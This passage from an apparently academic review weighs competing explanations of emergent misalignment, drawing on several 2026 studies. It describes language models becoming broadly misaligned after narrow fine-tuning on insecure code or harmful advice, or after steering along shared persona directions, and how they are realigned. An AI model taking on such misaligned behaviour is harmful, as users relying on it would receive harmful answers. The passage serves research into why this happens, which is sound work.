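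An experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this account. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so that it no longer suggested a malicious author, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Nadaf's results give some further support. The persona subspaces he extracted for four unrelated subjects overlapped far more than expected by chance. When he added activity in the shared subspace to a model without any fine-tuning, up to 45% of its answers became misaligned.

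However, Nadaf did not reproduce the effect of the security-course framing in his own models' answers. Models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the course version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. He also tested whether the loss is flat along the persona directions, which would mean that solutions with a changed persona fill more of parameter space. The loss rose quadratically along these directions, and more steeply than along random ones. This rules out flatness as an explanation for why the persona changes so easily, but the test was on the original model and does not show how stable the solution is after fine-tuning.

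*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) altered the prior. Four models with different pretraining data started with different rates of misalignment, but all became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful advice. This result can be consistent with the Bayesian account. In the example with three authors, if new pretraining data make both reckless authors ten times rarer, the odds between them are still 1 to 3, so bad financial advice leads to the same result. A more informative test would use pretraining data that change those odds, for instance by including many authors who are reliable except on one subject. Until someone measures the odds independently, the account is compatible with almost any outcome.

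In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model takes on a new persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models misbehaved more on closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehavior. This pattern did not appear when they instead instructed a model to act as an evil persona.

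Changing only the format of the fine-tuning data, for example from advice to code, reduced broad misalignment by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues also found that removing a misalignment direction taken from a model trained on insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned. A single persona shared by all such models would not easily explain this. However, the features that Ustaomeroglu and Qu found with financial advice also reduced misalignment from code with security flaws, so some of the mechanism seems to carry over between domains.

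The pretrained model may still help explain the pattern with distance, because Li and colleagues measured the distances before fine-tuning. A prior defined directly on functions, such as a Gaussian process, makes no reference to authors or personas, but it can produce a similar pattern if it makes outputs for nearby prompts likely to change together.

Superficial features of the data complicate all these explanations. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but much of this apparent effect came from a difference in answer length. With that difference removed and the content kept the same, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.
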